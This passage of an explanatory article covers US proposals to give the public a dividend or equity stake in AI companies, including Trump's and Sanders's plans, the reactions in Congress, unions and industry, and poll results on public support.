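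Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, argued for taxing the companies instead: "JUST. TAX. THEM." The main counterargument is that an ordinary profit tax collects nothing from companies without profits, while a stake in them grows with their value. But shares may not give people any cash either. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Mueller that he expected no dividends "in any normal sense for a very long time".

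Warren's energy tax would avoid both problems, because a loss-making data centre still uses electricity. It would also reward companies for using less power, which should please people who live near data centres. But if chips became much more efficient, the revenue would not keep up with the industry's wealth, and the public's share of it could shrink.

In *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, Stanford supports a dividend but opposes government ownership, and objects that the current proposals all leave the shares with the government. If citizens held the shares in their own accounts, officials would have no shareholder votes to misuse, though millions of small shareholders might still press the government to rescue the companies.

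### Paying for consent

Trump argues that sharing the money will make Americans like AI better because they will benefit from it. In a more careful version of the argument, summarised by PYMNTS, S. Yash Kalash writes that small, non-controlling stakes could help with a "legitimacy crisis" at the big AI companies. Seeking support this way is not improper in itself. People often accept a disruptive project, such as a wind farm, once they share in the proceeds.

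Critics worry that the companies would be buying approval without fixing the problems. Investors told Axios that OpenAI's offer read like a "PR stunt" meant to suggest that the public could benefit while AI threatened people's jobs. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make money. Schneier and his co-author think AI billionaires accept the idea because they expect favourable policies worth more than the shares.

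These are guesses about motives, and a selfish offer can still be a good deal for the public. The more serious problem is that a cheque doesn't make a model safer or give anyone their job back. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, told Semafor that organising for protections at work was "a more responsible way" to make technology benefit people. She said such schemes from Trump "seem to never manifest". Tech Policy Press argues that companies that rely on public support should give back more than cheques, for example by paying for retraining and for tests of their models' safety.

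A government could pay a dividend and also regulate the companies. The objection holds only if the payment makes voters or politicians less interested in regulation, and a payment of a few dollars a year probably wouldn't do that.

### Allies and opponents in both parties

Trump and Sanders support very different plans. Trump's is voluntary, as Fortune (2026) points out, while Sanders's is compulsory. Even so, Trump said of Sanders that on economics "we have certain things that aren't that far apart", and some of their supporters agree.

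Republicans in the Senate are divided. Rounds, Cruz and Lummis are sceptical or opposed. Josh Hawley of Missouri considers big government and Big Tech close to the two worst actors in America. He doesn't want "big government owning Big Tech", but he is "a little bit warmer" to a sovereign wealth fund. John Kennedy of Louisiana said he trusted AI company leaders "like I trust the rest-stop bathroom". That kind of distrust could lead a senator to demand a public stake or to reject one.

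Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, likes the idea, and Kaine is open to discussing it. Angus King of Maine, an independent who usually votes with the Democrats, rejects it because he sees a "built-in conflict of interest" when a government regulates a company it partly owns.

Unions want a larger share for workers but haven't backed a dividend. Shuler said that the AFL-CIO had taken no position on Trump's earlier deals for stakes in other industries, and that ceding equity had not been part of its vision. She also opposes a moratorium on data centres and wants union members to build them.

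Free-market groups are the most united, and they object to both Trump's version and Sanders's. Huddleston and DeHaven write that a "voluntary" deal can't be an ordinary market bargain when the companies need federal contracts and approvals. They also blame the Trump administration's stakes in more than 20 companies for setting a precedent that Sanders now wants to use. American Action Forum warns that a government shareholder would protect established companies and discourage innovation.

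The companies disagree too. OpenAI proposed a stake, while executives at Microsoft and Meta reacted coldly. An unnamed AI lobbyist told Mueller in June that even the companies that praised the idea would make no real effort to carry it out. Four months later, Anthropic announced a plan to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which is some evidence against the lobbyist's claim, though Anthropic would own the fund.

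### What the polls found

Polls suggest that the public is much keener on an AI dividend than Congress is. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 adults from 3 to 8 June, with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. Respondents could select any of seven policies they would ask state or federal policymakers to adopt. The most popular, selected by 39.9%, was to "Tax AI companies and data centers" and redistribute the money "using an AI dividend payment to all Americans". Free retraining (37.3%), easier unemployment benefits (36.3%) and ending tax breaks for data centres (35.9%) were close behind. The 60% who did not select the dividend were not necessarily against it.

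A second Verasight survey asked 1,690 adults about Sanders's plan between 18 and 29 June. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) describes the question as whether people supported a law that would make AI companies hand half of their shares to a publicly owned fund. At random, some respondents saw a version that named Sanders and others saw one that didn't:

| | Sanders not named | Sanders named |
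|---|---|---|
| All adults | 69% | 64% |
| Republicans | 59% | 48% |

When the question didn't name the senator, 82% of Democrats and 77% of independents favoured the plan. Naming him lowered support among Republicans by 11 points, which suggests that some of them were judging him more than the plan. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* cautions that the wording of such questions affects the answers. A fund "owned by the American public" sounds more attractive than one run by presidential nominees, and people might answer differently if told that their retirement savings could lose value.

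Support for federal stakes in companies was already high before the AI proposals. The Washington Times (2025) reported in August 2025, just after the Intel deal, that 71% of 600 people surveyed by PUP Research favoured such stakes, with slightly more support among Republicans than Democrats.

A much larger survey did present the case against each policy. *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (August 2026), by CSAIP, a group that develops economic policies for AI, covers 79 policies. Respondents read short arguments on both sides and had no undecided option. More people supported than opposed 61 of the 79, but training and employment policies did significantly better than those based on taxation or public ownership. This fits Shuler's view that workers care more about their jobs than about returns on shares.

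In Verasight's second survey, 81% of adults, and 80% of Republicans, also wanted the government to be able to block an AI system that posed a risk. If 69% of Americans want half of the companies' stock and 81% want the government to have this power, at least half want both.
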